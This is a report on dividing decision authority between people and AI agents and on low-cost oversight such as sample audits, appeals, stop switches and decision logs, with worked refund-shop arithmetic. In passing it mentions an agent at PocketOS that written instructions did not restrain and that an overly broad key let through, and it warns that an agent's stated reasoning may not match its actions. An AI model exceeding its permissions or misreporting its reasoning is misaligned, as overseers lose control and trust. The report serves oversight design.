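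A reviewer who could not realistically have caught an error may still be blamed for it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the reviewer to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, at the expense of the nearest person, who had limited control over it.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators turned off emergency pumps because they thought the reactor had too much water, when it had too little. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so they inferred it from a tank that stayed full. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error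 in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that focusing on them drew attention away from the people who designed the control room and those who ran the plant.

An office reviewer can end up in the same position. The vitamin D patient's refusal letter carried the name of a doctor who, according to ProPublica, refused about 60,000 claims in one month. She had not designed PxDx, and if she had not opened the file, she could have explained only the general rule. Similarly, punishing a clerk who confirms 400 refunds a day would not make the shop accountable for its refund agent, because whoever set her quota has more to explain than she does.

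### What makes a review real

A clerk who confirms 400 refunds in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, she has time for 48. If a proper check also catches 60% of errors, checking 48 refunds at random finds more errors than rushing through all 400, unless the rushed checks catch more than about 7%. She would find even more by choosing the doubtful ones. A shop that cannot afford more clerks should therefore ask her to check fewer refunds and admit that nobody reviews the rest.

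The extra time helps only if she can check something other than the agent's own account. The agent's summary will repeat whatever the agent misread, so she needs the customer's photograph and the courier's original record. She can also write down her own answer before she sees the agent's, which prevents her from counting the same evidence twice. This takes as long as deciding the case from scratch, so it suits a sample of cases better than all of them. When she can find out something the agent cannot, for example by telephoning the depot, she and the agent are dividing the work in the way that Vaccaro and colleagues associate with better results.

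She also needs authority, so that her refusal stops the payment and her manager can't quietly reverse it. In the model of Athey and colleagues, this authority makes it worthwhile for her to investigate. The patients suing UnitedHealth allege that its employees had no such authority. But the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment had full authority, and many used it to replace good recommendations with bad decisions. Authority improves decisions most when the person who has it also has information that the AI lacks.

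Disagreeing with the AI also has to be worth the effort. If approving a refund the AI recommends takes one click and refusing it takes a ten-minute report, a shop clerk whose manager counts completed cases will approve nearly everything. But if the shop rewarded her for each disagreement, she would start overturning correct decisions. The shop should instead score her on cases where it later learns the right answer, counting both the errors she caught and the correct decisions she changed.

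Even a well-designed reward may not keep a clerk attentive if the agent is very good. The recruiters could earn a bonus worth half an hour's pay, yet those with the 85% system spent no longer on each application than those with no AI. If the shop's agent made one error in 2,000 refunds, a clerk who checked 48 a day would see one about every two months. To keep her looking for errors, the shop would have to add some deliberate ones.

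## Dividing decision rights between people and AI

A shop that cannot check every refund has to decide in advance which ones its AI agent may settle alone. *Designing Decision Rights for AI* offers a method for making that choice, called the AI Decision Matrix. Ina Sebastian, Peter Weill, Thomas Haskamp and Jan vom Brocke published the paper in June 2026 for MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (CISR), which studies how companies use technology.

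### The AI Decision Matrix

The matrix sorts decisions by ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is low when the data is enough to determine the answer, and high when reasonable people could interpret the same facts differently. Risk is low when a mistake would do little damage and the company could undo it, and high when a mistake would seriously affect the company's finances, operations or reputation.

Each decision also has three parts. Framing means defining the problem, the constraints and what would count as success. Acting covers gathering information, comparing options, authorising one and carrying it out. Learning means monitoring the results, making sure someone is accountable for them, and improving the system.

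| Type of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Who frames | Who acts | Who learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | People, by fixing the rules in advance | AI | AI, while a process owner watches for patterns |
| Consequential | Low | High | People, by setting limits and a tolerance for risk | AI, while people monitor it and handle exceptions | A risk owner with authority to change the AI |
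| Exploratory | High | Low | People and AI together | AI, while people monitor it | The people or teams using the AI |
| Strategic | High | High | An executive sponsor | People, with support from AI | An executive sponsor |

A company that separates setting a standard, acting on it and reviewing the results can hand one of these to AI without the others. For example, an AI agent can pay refunds while people decide what a fair refund is and check whether last month's refunds were fair.

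MIT CISR's most debatable advice is to let AI make consequential decisions if the rules are clear. It argues that having a person approve each case slows the service and may not improve it. Many managers would still want a person to approve every decision that could be costly.

### One New Zealand's rules

The examples come from One New Zealand, a telecommunications company that was running more than 50 AI agents in early 2026. In a routine case, an agent turns a marketer's request into a database query and produces a list of customers for a campaign. This takes 60% less time than before. Marketing staff still review each list, but may give the agent more freedom as they gain confidence in it. Exploratory work includes drafting ideas for campaigns. For a strategic decision about how to manage power across the network, 15 agents analyse data and people decide.

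One NZ treats upgrading a customer's plan or opening a support ticket as a consequential decision when an AI agent does it. Its leaders ruled that the company must never get a customer's price wrong, and they use that rule to decide which customer interactions need a human in the loop. The company tries each new agent on a small group of customers first.

No AI system or employee can guarantee that every price will be right. But the rule is useful because it lets the company identify an unacceptable error and look for ways to prevent it before anyone has measured how often the agent makes it. For example, software could copy the price from the billing system instead of letting a language model write it, which would probably be safer than asking an employee to glance at each reply. A similar rule about refund terms might have stopped Air Canada from misinforming Jake Moffatt.

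One NZ requires every AI agent to have a named owner in the business before it goes live. For example, the chief financial officer owned an agent that reconciles accounts, while a finance specialist in the AI team developed it and looked after it daily. This gives accountability to someone senior enough to change or stop the agent, and the daily work to someone with time for it.

There is little evidence about how well these rules work. As an example of consequential decisions, MIT CISR reports that agents resolve more than 60% of questions in One NZ's app. The earlier briefing *Business Models in the AI Era* (Weill, Sebastian and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar figure for agents that answer common queries from prepaid customers. Answering a question is usually less risky than changing someone's account, so a resolution rate for questions is weak evidence that agents can safely do both.

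One NZ also expects to eventually let AI respond to power outages on its own, according to Weill and colleagues. The matrix assigns such decisions to people for now. If the company goes ahead, it should be able to say whether the decision has become less ambiguous or the company has simply accepted more risk.

### Who rates the risk

MIT CISR based the matrix on 30 interviews (29, according to a caption) with 27 executives at nine companies in telecommunications, financial services, manufacturing and law. Member companies fund the centre, and One NZ approved the material about itself. The interviews are a reasonable source on how executives think about delegation, but the briefing does not compare results at companies that divide decisions this way with results elsewhere. Its claim that companies that divide decisions well will move faster and reduce risk is a prediction.

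The definition of risk covers harm to the company but does not mention harm to customers. In the earlier example, a payment company that wrongly closes a small trader's account causes a loss of $5,000 but bears only $100 of it. If the company counts only its own loss, it could classify the closure as routine and let AI decide alone. If it also counts the trader's loss, the closure is consequential and needs a risk owner.

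At One NZ, leaders set the tolerance for risk and each business unit defines its own uses of AI. A manager who rates a decision as low-risk avoids having to supervise it, so a company should not leave the rating entirely to the unit that benefits. It could rate each decision by the total loss it could cause, whoever bears it, and have someone who handles complaints check the rating.

Ambiguity is also easy to misjudge, because a decision can look clear simply because the data lack a fact that would complicate it. In the case of the split boots, the dates clearly supported a refusal, but refusing would have been wrong because of the delay at the depot.

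*Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?* (Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues, 2026) makes the available knowledge a separate test for dividing decisions between people and AI. The other tests are whether the task is routine, how serious a mistake would be, how clear the goal is, and how many solutions are possible. The paper's example of a good task for AI is checking car parts for paint defects, where a factory has thousands of past examples and the only options are to accept or reject. If a new kind of part arrives, a person starts checking the AI's decisions. People keep most of the authority over where to build a new factory, because the decision is rare and hard to undo.

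Marx and colleagues propose that an AI system hand back authority when it detects that it doesn't know enough to decide. Their paper doesn't test this, and an agent may not detect what it is missing. The shop's agent, for example, has no record of the depot and so no obvious reason to suspect a delay. A fixed rule that sends every claim with an incomplete courier record to a clerk would be more dependable.

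### Assigning the rights over refunds

Suppose the shop receives 400 refund claims a day, about 20 of them for more than $100. It could divide the decisions as follows.

| Decision | What the AI agent may do | Limit | What triggers escalation | Named owner | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small refunds | Pay or refuse | $100 a claim and $20,000 a day | An incomplete courier record, an injury or a disputed refusal | Head of customer service | Any shift supervisor |
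| Large refunds | Recommend an answer and prepare the payment | No payment or refusal until a clerk decides | A claim over $1,000, which goes to a manager | Head of customer service | Any shift supervisor |
| Suspected fraud | Hold the payment and collect records | 48 hours, with no accusation or account closure | Every case, which goes to an investigator | Head of risk | The investigator on duty |
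| Changes to refund policy | Analyse past claims and suggest changes | No access to the policy or to its own instructions | Twenty similar exceptions in a month | Operations director | Finance director |

Small refunds are routine, and at the error and review costs used earlier, human review saves money only when a mistake would cost more than $125. A $100 limit on automatic approvals therefore leaves some margin. The daily cap limits the damage if a faulty rule starts approving everything. Wrong refusals need a different safeguard because the customer bears the loss and the shop may never hear about it, so the shop sends any disputed refusal to a clerk.

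Large refunds are consequential, so MIT CISR's approach would let AI settle those with clear rules. The shop can be stricter because it handles so few large refunds. At ten minutes each, 20 claims take a clerk three hours and 20 minutes.

Suspected fraud is ambiguous and high-risk, which makes it strategic under the matrix, but an executive cannot decide every case. The head of risk can set the rules on what counts as suspicious and leave individual cases to investigators. The agent may hold a payment because a hold, unlike a false accusation, is easy to reverse. If nobody reviews the case within 48 hours, the hold ends and the claim goes to the head of risk.

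The owner, the head of customer service, may be away when something goes wrong on a Saturday, so someone else can stop the agent. A supervisor who stops the agent also needs clerks ready to take over the claims it was handling. The shop should enforce the limits through the agent's permissions, since written instructions did not stop the agent at PocketOS.

*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis et al., 2026) distinguishes between the decisions an agent may make (its authority) and how independently it makes them in practice (its autonomy). Two shops could both let an agent settle claims of up to $100, but one agent might consult a clerk on half of them and the other on almost none. The $100 limit doesn't show this difference, so a shop should also track how often its agent consults a clerk.

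The boots cost $90, but the courier record is incomplete, so under these rules the agent passes the claim to a clerk. The clerk calls the depot, learns of the delay and pays the claim if the shop has authorised her to make exceptions to the 30-day rule. After 20 such exceptions in a month, the operations director receives a proposal to count the 30 days from delivery. If he accepts it and the shop starts recording delivery dates, the agent can settle the next such claim alone.

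### Explaining a decision that someone else made

Employees who lack authority over a decision may still have to explain it to the customer. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who used AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. The five finance workers were bank staff and a loan officer whose software approved or refused loans. One said, "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it".

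The loan officer described two friends with very similar circumstances, only one of whom got a loan, and could not explain why. Two branch managers recalled bankruptcies that followed medical-insurance problems or natural disasters. They thought these circumstances mattered, but the software gave them little opportunity to add such facts or change the result.

The finance workers wanted reasons they could pass on to customers, and advice on what would lead to a different answer. Doctors, who kept the final decision, wanted information that would help them check the AI's advice. In the management group, a recruiting director could formally reject a recommendation, but said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". An organisation can therefore formally give an employee the right to decide while making that right hard to use.

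The evidence is limited. Almost all the interviewees in each role worked in one industry, so some of the differences between roles may reflect banking or medicine rather than the division of authority. Lee and colleagues did not interview customers or the people who chose the systems. The interviews took place in 2024 or earlier, because a 2024 paper reported the second half of the same sessions. Newer systems can probably give fuller explanations, though these may be fluent but false.

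Lee and colleagues advise organisations to decide, before deploying AI, where in a decision it will be used, who will answer for its output and what that person will need. In the shop, a clerk who has to explain a refused claim should be able to see the rule and records behind the refusal, and to reopen the claim.

### Adjusting authority as evidence arrives

One NZ widens an agent's authority gradually, starting with a small group of customers. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, turns gradual delegation into a mathematical policy and tests it on investment decisions. The firm blends the AI's recommendation with that of its usual process:

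decision = *α* × AI recommendation + (1 − *α*) × usual recommendation.

The weight *α* measures the AI's authority on a scale from 0 to 1. With *α* at 0.3, the firm moves its investments 30% of the way towards what the AI recommends. A refund is usually a yes-or-no decision, so a shop could treat *α* as the share of small refund claims that the agent settles alone.

The policy repeats the same steps each period. Suppose the shop wants to know whether it is having a normal day or facing a wave of fraudulent claims.

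1. **Carry forward yesterday's belief.** Yesterday the shop put the chance of a fraud wave at 5%. In its experience, a wave starts after 5% of normal days and continues after 80% of days that already have one. Before looking at today's claims, it puts the chance at 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.80, or 8.75%.
2. **Add today's evidence.** The AI reads the claims and gives a fraud wave a probability of 70%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, combines the two figures: (0.70 × 0.0875) ÷ (0.70 × 0.0875 + 0.30 × 0.9125), or about 18%.
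3. **Measure the risk of delegating.** Dixon's "Belief-at-Risk" is *H*(1 + *D*)*C*. *H* measures uncertainty, from 0 when the shop is sure to 1 when it thinks both possibilities equally likely. *D* measures how far the belief has moved since yesterday, and *C* is the expected loss. If a normal day costs $1,000 and a fraud wave $20,000, Belief-at-Risk rises from 0.56 to 3.42 (in thousands of dollars, assuming the belief was steady before today).
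4. **Choose the authority.** The firm weighs the value of using the AI against Belief-at-Risk and other costs. In a simplified version, the shop picks the *α* that gives the highest value of 4*α* − (Belief-at-Risk × *α*) − 2*α*². If it can choose 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, the agent's share falls from 75% to 25%.

Dixon's full version also accounts for how today's choice affects later ones. The AI's authority narrows when Belief-at-Risk rises and widens when its evidence becomes more valuable. Dixon proves both results, but they follow fairly directly from how the policy penalises risk and rewards good evidence.

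The AI's stated confidence does not change its authority, which is sensible because an AI can be confidently wrong. But the 70% in the second step also came from the AI, so a system that exaggerates its probabilities can still influence how much authority it gets.

A more serious flaw is that the risk measure falls as the shop becomes sure of bad news, because it multiplies the expected loss by uncertainty. If the shop is steadily 99% certain that it faces a fraud wave, Belief-at-Risk drops to 1.60, and the simplified rule raises the agent's share from 25% to 50% just when the expected loss is highest. Dixon's full formula includes a separate penalty for operational risk, which could prevent this, and Dixon allows firms to substitute another measure. A firm that copies the published measure should test this case first.

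Dixon ran 500 simulations for each of four kinds of AI. The table gives average annual growth.

| Simulated AI | Usual process alone | AI alone | Adaptive policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The policy limits the damage from poor AI but gives up much of the benefit of good AI. With the fragile system, the largest fall in the portfolio's value averaged 12.5% under the policy, compared with 34.8% for AI alone.

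The results on historical market data are less encouraging. As Dixon improved the quality of the AI's evidence, the policy raised the AI's authority from 26% to 76%, as intended. But the investments' Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, fell from 1.54 to −0.08.

Dixon also compared the policy with five simpler rules and ranked it first overall. Half of that ranking came from a score that penalises risky delegation in much the same way as the objective the policy was built to maximise. On the Sharpe ratio alone, the policy tied with a simple rule based on the AI's stated confidence.

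### Rare failures and changed conditions

A good record is weak evidence about rare failures. Suppose the shop thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent has a hidden fault that causes a disaster once in 10,000 claims. After 2,000 claims without a disaster, that chance falls only to 8.3% by Bayes' rule, because a faulty agent would get through 2,000 claims safely about 82% of the time. A manager who has seen five days without a disaster may feel much more reassured than this small change justifies. Dixon's simulations include AI that becomes unreliable, but they do not separately test failures this rare.

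The policy can go wrong in another way when conditions change, because Bayes' rule can never raise the probability of an unlisted condition above zero. If the shop lists only normal days and fraud waves, the policy will classify a courier strike as one or the other. It also relies on past chances of moving between conditions, so it may react slowly when new conditions arrive faster than they used to.

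Unlike investors, who see their returns every day, a shop may never learn that a refusal was wrong, so it has to collect evidence deliberately. Before raising the limit for small refunds from $100 to $200, the head of customer service should look at claims in that range, because an agent that handles $40 refunds well may do worse on larger ones. By the earlier arithmetic, if a mistake costs $200, skipping review makes sense when the error rate is below 1.25%, and 240 claims without an error would be reasonable evidence of that. Clerks already decide these claims, so they can record their answers before seeing the agent's. At ten such claims a day, collecting 240 would take about five weeks.

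The shop should be quicker to narrow the agent's authority than to widen it. After one serious error, a supervisor can restore the old limit before investigating. The shop should also return to the old limit when the supplier changes the underlying model or when the refund policy changes, because part of the agent's record then reflects a model or policy no longer in use. It should keep the daily cap however good the record is, because the cap protects against failures too rare to have appeared in the record.

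### How much to hand over

The first argument for delegating decisions widely to AI is that waiting for people to make them slows work down. Wright (2026), in *How One NZ cut provisioning time from 10 days to 10 minutes*, reports that One NZ can now activate a business customer's mobile service in under ten minutes, which used to take up to ten days. Wright manages automation at One NZ, and the article promotes the software supplier. It compares the slowest old cases with fast new ones and gives no error rate. Much of the time saved may also come from connecting previously unconnected systems rather than from taking decisions away from people.

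Delegating only part of a decision can also save a lot of time. During a major storm, One NZ's AI agents checked which sites had lost power, estimated how long batteries would last and recommended what to do. According to Weill and colleagues, this took minutes instead of hours, and people still made the final decision.

Another advantage of AI agents is that they apply rules consistently, though this includes bad rules. More autonomy does not always improve results. Trumpler and colleagues simulated a supply chain in which companies order beer from one another, and found only a weak link between an agent's autonomy and costs. Greater autonomy helped companies near the start of the chain and harmed those closer to the customer.

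The argument for delegating decisions to AI is strongest when the AI is more accurate than the people reviewing it, as in Dell'Acqua's experiment, where recruiters did worse by overruling an almost perfect system. Konsynski, Kathuria and Karhade (2024), in *Cognitive Reapportionment and the Art of Letting Go*, warn that people who are reluctant to give up decisions may miss gains in efficiency, productivity and safety. They would hand decisions over only once trust in the technology passes a threshold. They do not test this, and a measured error rate would be a better criterion than trust, because people can trust a bad system.

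Konsynski and colleagues would have AI apply rules and, to some extent, find patterns. They would leave people to come up with plausible explanations for odd facts, such as that a parcel had been stuck in a depot. This division may be sensible for a particular system, but it depends on what AI cannot yet do well, so a firm would have to keep revising it as AI improves. A lasting reason to reserve a decision for people must hold even if the AI is more accurate.

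It is hard to settle whether a person or an AI system should decide to accuse a customer of fraud. Suppose an investigator wrongly accuses 5% of the honest customers she examines, and an AI system would wrongly accuse 2%. If 1,000 honest customers come under suspicion, leaving the decision to her means 30 more false accusations, which anyone who wants a person to decide has to justify.

One reason to have a person decide is that the accused customer can give that person new facts and hold them accountable. However, the shop could achieve much of this by letting AI decide first and giving customers a proper appeal. It may be better to require the AI and the investigator to agree before the shop accuses anyone. If their errors were independent, only about one of the 1,000 honest customers would be falsely accused. The real number would be higher because both read the same records. Requiring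 agreement would also leave more fraud undetected. But a person would answer for every accusation, and the shop would still benefit from the AI's accuracy.

Public opinion gives some support for keeping people involved. One NZ's *The Trust Imperative* (2026), a survey of 1,001 New Zealanders, found that 68% would be more comfortable with AI in customer service if they had a clear option to talk to a person. Only about a quarter were comfortable with AI in healthcare, and fewer than a third in banking and finance. The survey measured comfort, so it does not establish that people would accept a less accurate decision to have a human make it.

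The case for reserving a decision for people is clearest when the decision has no correct answer. Whether the shop should be generous to customers who damage their own boots depends on what its owners want the business to be and what they think customers deserve. Similarly, how much authority the agent should have depends on which losses the shop is willing to impose on other people. An AI system could predict to the dollar what a 60-day refund limit would cost, but the operations director would still have to decide whether to offer it.

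## Oversight without a dedicated governance team

Under the shop's refund rules, the head of customer service, the head of risk, supervisors and clerks all have tasks, but none of them oversees AI full-time. Many organisations have nobody who does, but they can still catch most repeated errors with their existing staff if each task belongs to a particular person and is small enough to get done in a busy week.

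### Six practices and what they cost

Suppose the shop has grown. It now uses eight AI systems, and its refund agent makes 2,000 decisions a day. The times in the table are rough estimates for a business of that size.

| Practice | Who does it | Rough cost | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of AI systems | Operations manager | Two days, then two hours a quarter | A system that nobody approved or owns |
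| Decision log | Whoever set up the agent | One day, plus storage | An error that nobody could otherwise trace |
| Sample audit | A clerk | $75 a day for 50 checks | A fault that keeps repeating |
| Appeal to a person | A clerk who can change the decision | Ten minutes a case | A wrong refusal, or a fact missing from the records |
| A way to stop each system | Shift supervisor | One hour a quarter to test | An error that continues after someone notices it |
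| Review after an incident | Named owner and a colleague from another team | Three hours each | The same failure happening again |

The first step is to list the AI systems in use, because nobody can check a system they don't know about. The consultancy RockCyber suggests recording each system's owner, its vendor, the data it touches and the decision it influences, and updating the list at least quarterly. Managers will leave out tools that their staff adopted without asking. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) recommends looking for these in login records, network traffic and expense claims for AI subscriptions. For a small company, spending an hour checking its card statements is probably the easiest way to start.

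A log should record what the agent saw as well as what it did. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, warns that an agent's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. It advises organisations to log high-risk actions first and to prevent anyone from deleting records of failures.

IMDA also tells organisations to give users a human contact if they are dissatisfied with a decision. Appeals can reveal a fault faster than an audit. If a rule wrongly refuses 100 customers a day and only 5% of them appeal, the shop gets five appeals on the first day. One clerk may well see the pattern after reading all five, but probably nobody will if five clerks read one each. Appeals are unlikely to reveal overpayments, because few customers complain about them.

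To test the stop procedure, a supervisor should switch the agent off for an hour and have clerks handle its queue. The supervisor can also ask the agent to do something forbidden, such as pay a refund above its limit, to check that the software blocks the request. IMDA recommends denying an agent's action by default when its approver is unavailable, so an action that needs approval at 2 a.m. has to wait until someone arrives.

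An incident review should establish what let the error through, how long it lasted, and whether any of the other seven systems could have the same fault. The owner needs a colleague from another team there, because an owner has an obvious reason to blame the clerk. Official guidance on this is still thin. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants, held by America's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The report leaves evidence collection, and the respective duties of developers, deployers and users, for future work. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence". Dickey, in *AI by any other name*, explains that a White House order of September 2026 told federal agencies to use the term in place of "AI".)

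### What 50 checks a day can find

Suppose a faulty rule causes errors in 100 of the agent's 2,000 daily decisions, or 5%, and a reviewer checks 50 decisions a day at random. If she has a 60% chance of spotting an error when she checks a wrong decision, each check has a 3% chance (0.05 × 0.6) of finding one. The chance that all 50 checks find nothing is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%, so she has about a 78% chance of finding at least one error on the first day. By the end of the second day, that chance rises to 95%.

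At $1.50 each, 50 checks a day cost $75, while checking everything costs $3,000. If each error costs $40, full review would cost more than it saved even while the fault lasted, since it would prevent about 60 errors a day, worth $2,400.

The next table shows the effect of sample size. The last column assumes the shop fixes the rule at the end of the day the reviewer first finds an error.

| Checks a day | Cost a day | Chance of finding an error on day one | Average loss from the fault |
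|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | $22.50 | 37% | $10,900 |
| 50 | $75 | 78% | $5,100 |
| 200 | $300 | 99.8% | $4,000 |

If nobody noticed the fault for 14 days, it would cost $56,000, so even the smallest sample prevents most of the loss. Fifty checks may be more than the shop needs, because they cost about $19,200 a year more than 15 checks and save about $5,800 more per fault. They are worth the extra money only if the shop expects more than three such faults a year, or if errors cost well over $40.

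At these costs, a clerk paid $30 an hour has three minutes for each check. If a proper check takes ten minutes, $75 pays for only 15 checks. Those checks would still have a 96% chance of finding an error within a week.

Spreading the checks out also matters. If the shop did all 700 checks once a fortnight instead of 50 a day, it would pay the same, but a fault would run for a week on average before anyone looked, costing about $28,000. Dayos, an automation company whose practice IMDA describes, lets an AI agent close about 60% of its internal IT requests, such as password resets, on its own. A reviewer audits a cross-section of these requests "biweekly", which could mean twice a week or once a fortnight. Dayos can wait longer between checks because every action in this group is reversible. An engineer must approve what the agent proposes for another 30% of requests, and the agent does not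 touch the riskiest 10%.

A single error is weak evidence that the agent is following a faulty rule. If the agent normally gets 2% of decisions wrong, a reviewer will find an ordinary error on nearly half of all days. She should record why each decision was wrong and report a problem when two errors have the same cause. With 50 checks a day, she has about an 81% chance of finding two errors from the faulty rule within two days.

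### Why sampling misses rare, severe errors

Suppose one decision in 10,000 causes a loss of $5,000, for example because the agent sends a business customer's refund to the wrong account. At 2,000 decisions a day, this happens about once every five days. Fifty random checks a day cover 2.5% of decisions, and the reviewer spots 60% of the errors she sees, so the audit catches 1.5% of these mistakes. On average, she would find the first one after about 333 days, when about 67 mistakes would have cost a total of $333,000. Checking ten times as many decisions would cut the wait to about 33 days but cost $750 a day.

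A customer who is missing $5,000 will probably complain long before the audit finds anything, so appeals are the better way to detect this kind of loss. To prevent the first loss, the shop has to rely on narrow permissions and approval of irreversible actions, because neither appeals nor audits can do so.

Staff who know where errors are likely can also direct some of the checks there. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 daily claims have incomplete courier records and the agent gets a fifth of those wrong. Fifty random checks would have a 26% chance of finding at least one of these errors on the first day, while 20 checks within that group would have a 92% chance. The shop should keep the rest of its sample random, because targeted checks miss errors outside the groups staff thought to check.

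### What NIST, ISO and Singapore ask of a small organisation

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary, and organisations of any size can apply it "in varying degrees and capacities". It has four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (establish what a system does and whom it affects), measure (test and track the risks) and manage (act on them). NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) states that the actions under these functions are not a checklist and need not be taken in order.

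The individual provisions are quite close to the six practices. In NIST's comparison with the ISO standard, Govern 1.5 calls for regular monitoring and review, with clear roles and a set frequency, and Govern 1.6 calls for an inventory of AI systems, resourced according to the organisation's own risk priorities. Manage 2.4, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MANAGE-2.4*, calls for assigned responsibility to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems that do not perform as intended. An organisation could meet all of these with a spreadsheet, a rota and a tested off switch. But the framework sets no minimum, so a firm that does very little can still claim to follow it. NIST is revising the document, partly because the White House told it to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, but those removals do not affect these provisions.

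ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an AI management system, a repeatable way to set policy, assess risks and review the results. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard, so the organisation has to keep written evidence. NIST's comparison, based on the standard's final draft, lists separate clauses for assessing risks, deciding how to treat them, and assessing a system's impact. The impact assessment is the most useful addition, because a company's own risk assessment could easily overlook losses to its customers. A small firm can cover all three in a page or two for each system, and probably needs certification only if its customers ask for it.

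Singapore's framework is the most concrete of the three about AI agents. IMDA launched it in January 2026 and revised it in May. Compliance is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. It asks them to

- limit an agent's tools and data before deployment, preferably through access controls and not through written instructions;
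- give each agent its own identity, record it in a central catalogue and tie it to a person, a department or a supervising agent;
- require human approval at significant points, such as payments and permanent deletions, and audit whether the approvers are paying attention;
- test agents, release them gradually and keep monitoring them;
- tell users what an agent can do, and train employees so that they keep their basic skills.

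IMDA concedes that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale. Its sample division of duties includes leaders, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users, but in a company with 30 employees one person might fill three of those roles. Most of its examples come from large organisations or technology companies. A small firm that buys its agent can still follow the advice to ask vendors for logs of the agent's actions and access keys with narrow permissions, and to keep sensitive data away from any product that lacks them.

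IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule an agent, because a low rate may mean that they approve everything, but it may also mean that the agent is rarely wrong. If the agent is wrong 2% of the time and a diligent clerk catches 60% of its errors, she overrules only 1.2% of its decisions, which is close to the rate of a clerk who approves everything unread. IMDA also suggests tracking how long reviewers take, which helps to distinguish the two clerks. Inserting a few deliberate errors and checking whether reviewers catch them would distinguish them better.

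### Does dedicated governance pay?

IBM's latest annual study of data breaches is often read as evidence that AI governance saves money. According to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The average breach cost $4.99 million. ComplexDiscovery reports that breaches involving "shadow AI", AI tools that staff use without approval, cost an average of $5.39 million. It also reports that the share of organisations with shadow-AI incidents rose from 20% to 43%.

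Over the same period, the share without a finished AI governance policy rose from 63% to 68%. But according to ComplexDiscovery, the share with no policy at all fell from 41% to 35%, while the share still writing one rose from 22% to 33%. Five of the six controls measured in both years became less common, including approval before deployment, which fell from 45% to 38%. Regular audits for unapproved AI fell from 34% to 29%, but IBM (2025) gave the 34% as a share of organisations that had a policy, so the two figures may not have the same base.

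None of this shows that governance reduces the cost of a breach. Shadow-AI breaches cost about 8% more than average, but large companies probably have both more employees trying out tools and more data to lose. Ponemon draws a new, non-statistical sample each year and measures each factor separately, so the study cannot distinguish the effect of one control from that of a generally competent security team. It also includes only organisations that had a breach, so it leaves out any whose governance prevented one.

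The most suggestive figures concern access controls. Of the organisations with an AI-related breach, 92% lacked proper access controls on their AI systems, whereas 40% of all the organisations in the study applied some. Missing controls could plausibly lead to breaches, given what an overly broad key allowed at PocketOS. But an organisation that has just had a breach has looked for missing controls, and may judge its old ones more harshly than one that has not.

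The evidence on efficiency and revenue is weaker. IBM's *The phantom ROI in AI* says executives attribute 27% of their efficiency gains from AI to strong governance. That figure is an opinion, because executives cannot observe what they would have gained with weaker governance. In the Drexel University survey that Stuff describes, organisations with stronger governance were much more likely to turn early gains into lasting efficiency and revenue growth, but the article gives no figures for this comparison.

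A gap like Drexel's could appear even if governance had no effect. Suppose 80 of 100 well-run firms have strong governance, compared with 20 of 100 badly run firms. If 60% of the well-run firms and 30% of the badly run ones keep their gains, regardless of governance, then 54% of the firms with strong governance keep them, compared with 36% of the others. Financial gains from AI could also lead to stronger governance, since a firm that is making money from AI can afford people to oversee it.

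IBM sells governance and security products, which is a further reason for caution. Its page on returns also gets a basic figure wrong, though the error understates the cost of breaches. The page gives $4.44 million as the average cost of an American breach in 2025, but ComplexDiscovery puts the American figure at $10.22 million, and IBM's own numbers imply that $4.44 million was roughly the world average.

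A large firm could get better evidence from its own operations than from surveys that only ask firms what they already do. It could introduce sample audits in a randomly chosen half of its business units, then compare losses, complaints and staff time between the two halves six months later.

### Checks that use up the savings

The Drexel professor who wrote the Stuff article also describes how oversight meant to protect the gains from automation can undo them. Companies often see quick results when they first automate a task. As the systems spread, the companies add manual checks and approval steps. Decisions then slow down, employees find ways around the checks, and the benefits fade.

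Each of these steps can look reasonable when a manager adds it. But suppose the refund agent saves ten minutes a claim and the shop responds to every incident by adding a two-minute check to every claim. After five incidents, the saving is gone. Later checks also catch fewer errors. At the error and detection rates used earlier, the first check is worth $0.48 a claim, a second of the same quality is worth $0.19 because the first has already caught most of the errors, and a third is worth $0.08. These figures assume that reviewers work independently, but in practice the third may well trust the first two.

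The professor attributes the slowdown to checks that companies add late, and argues that clear responsibilities from the outset prevent it. The survey is consistent with this, but an approval step slows work down whether or not the firm planned it. The explanation also makes it easy to credit governance with the successes without counting the failures against it.

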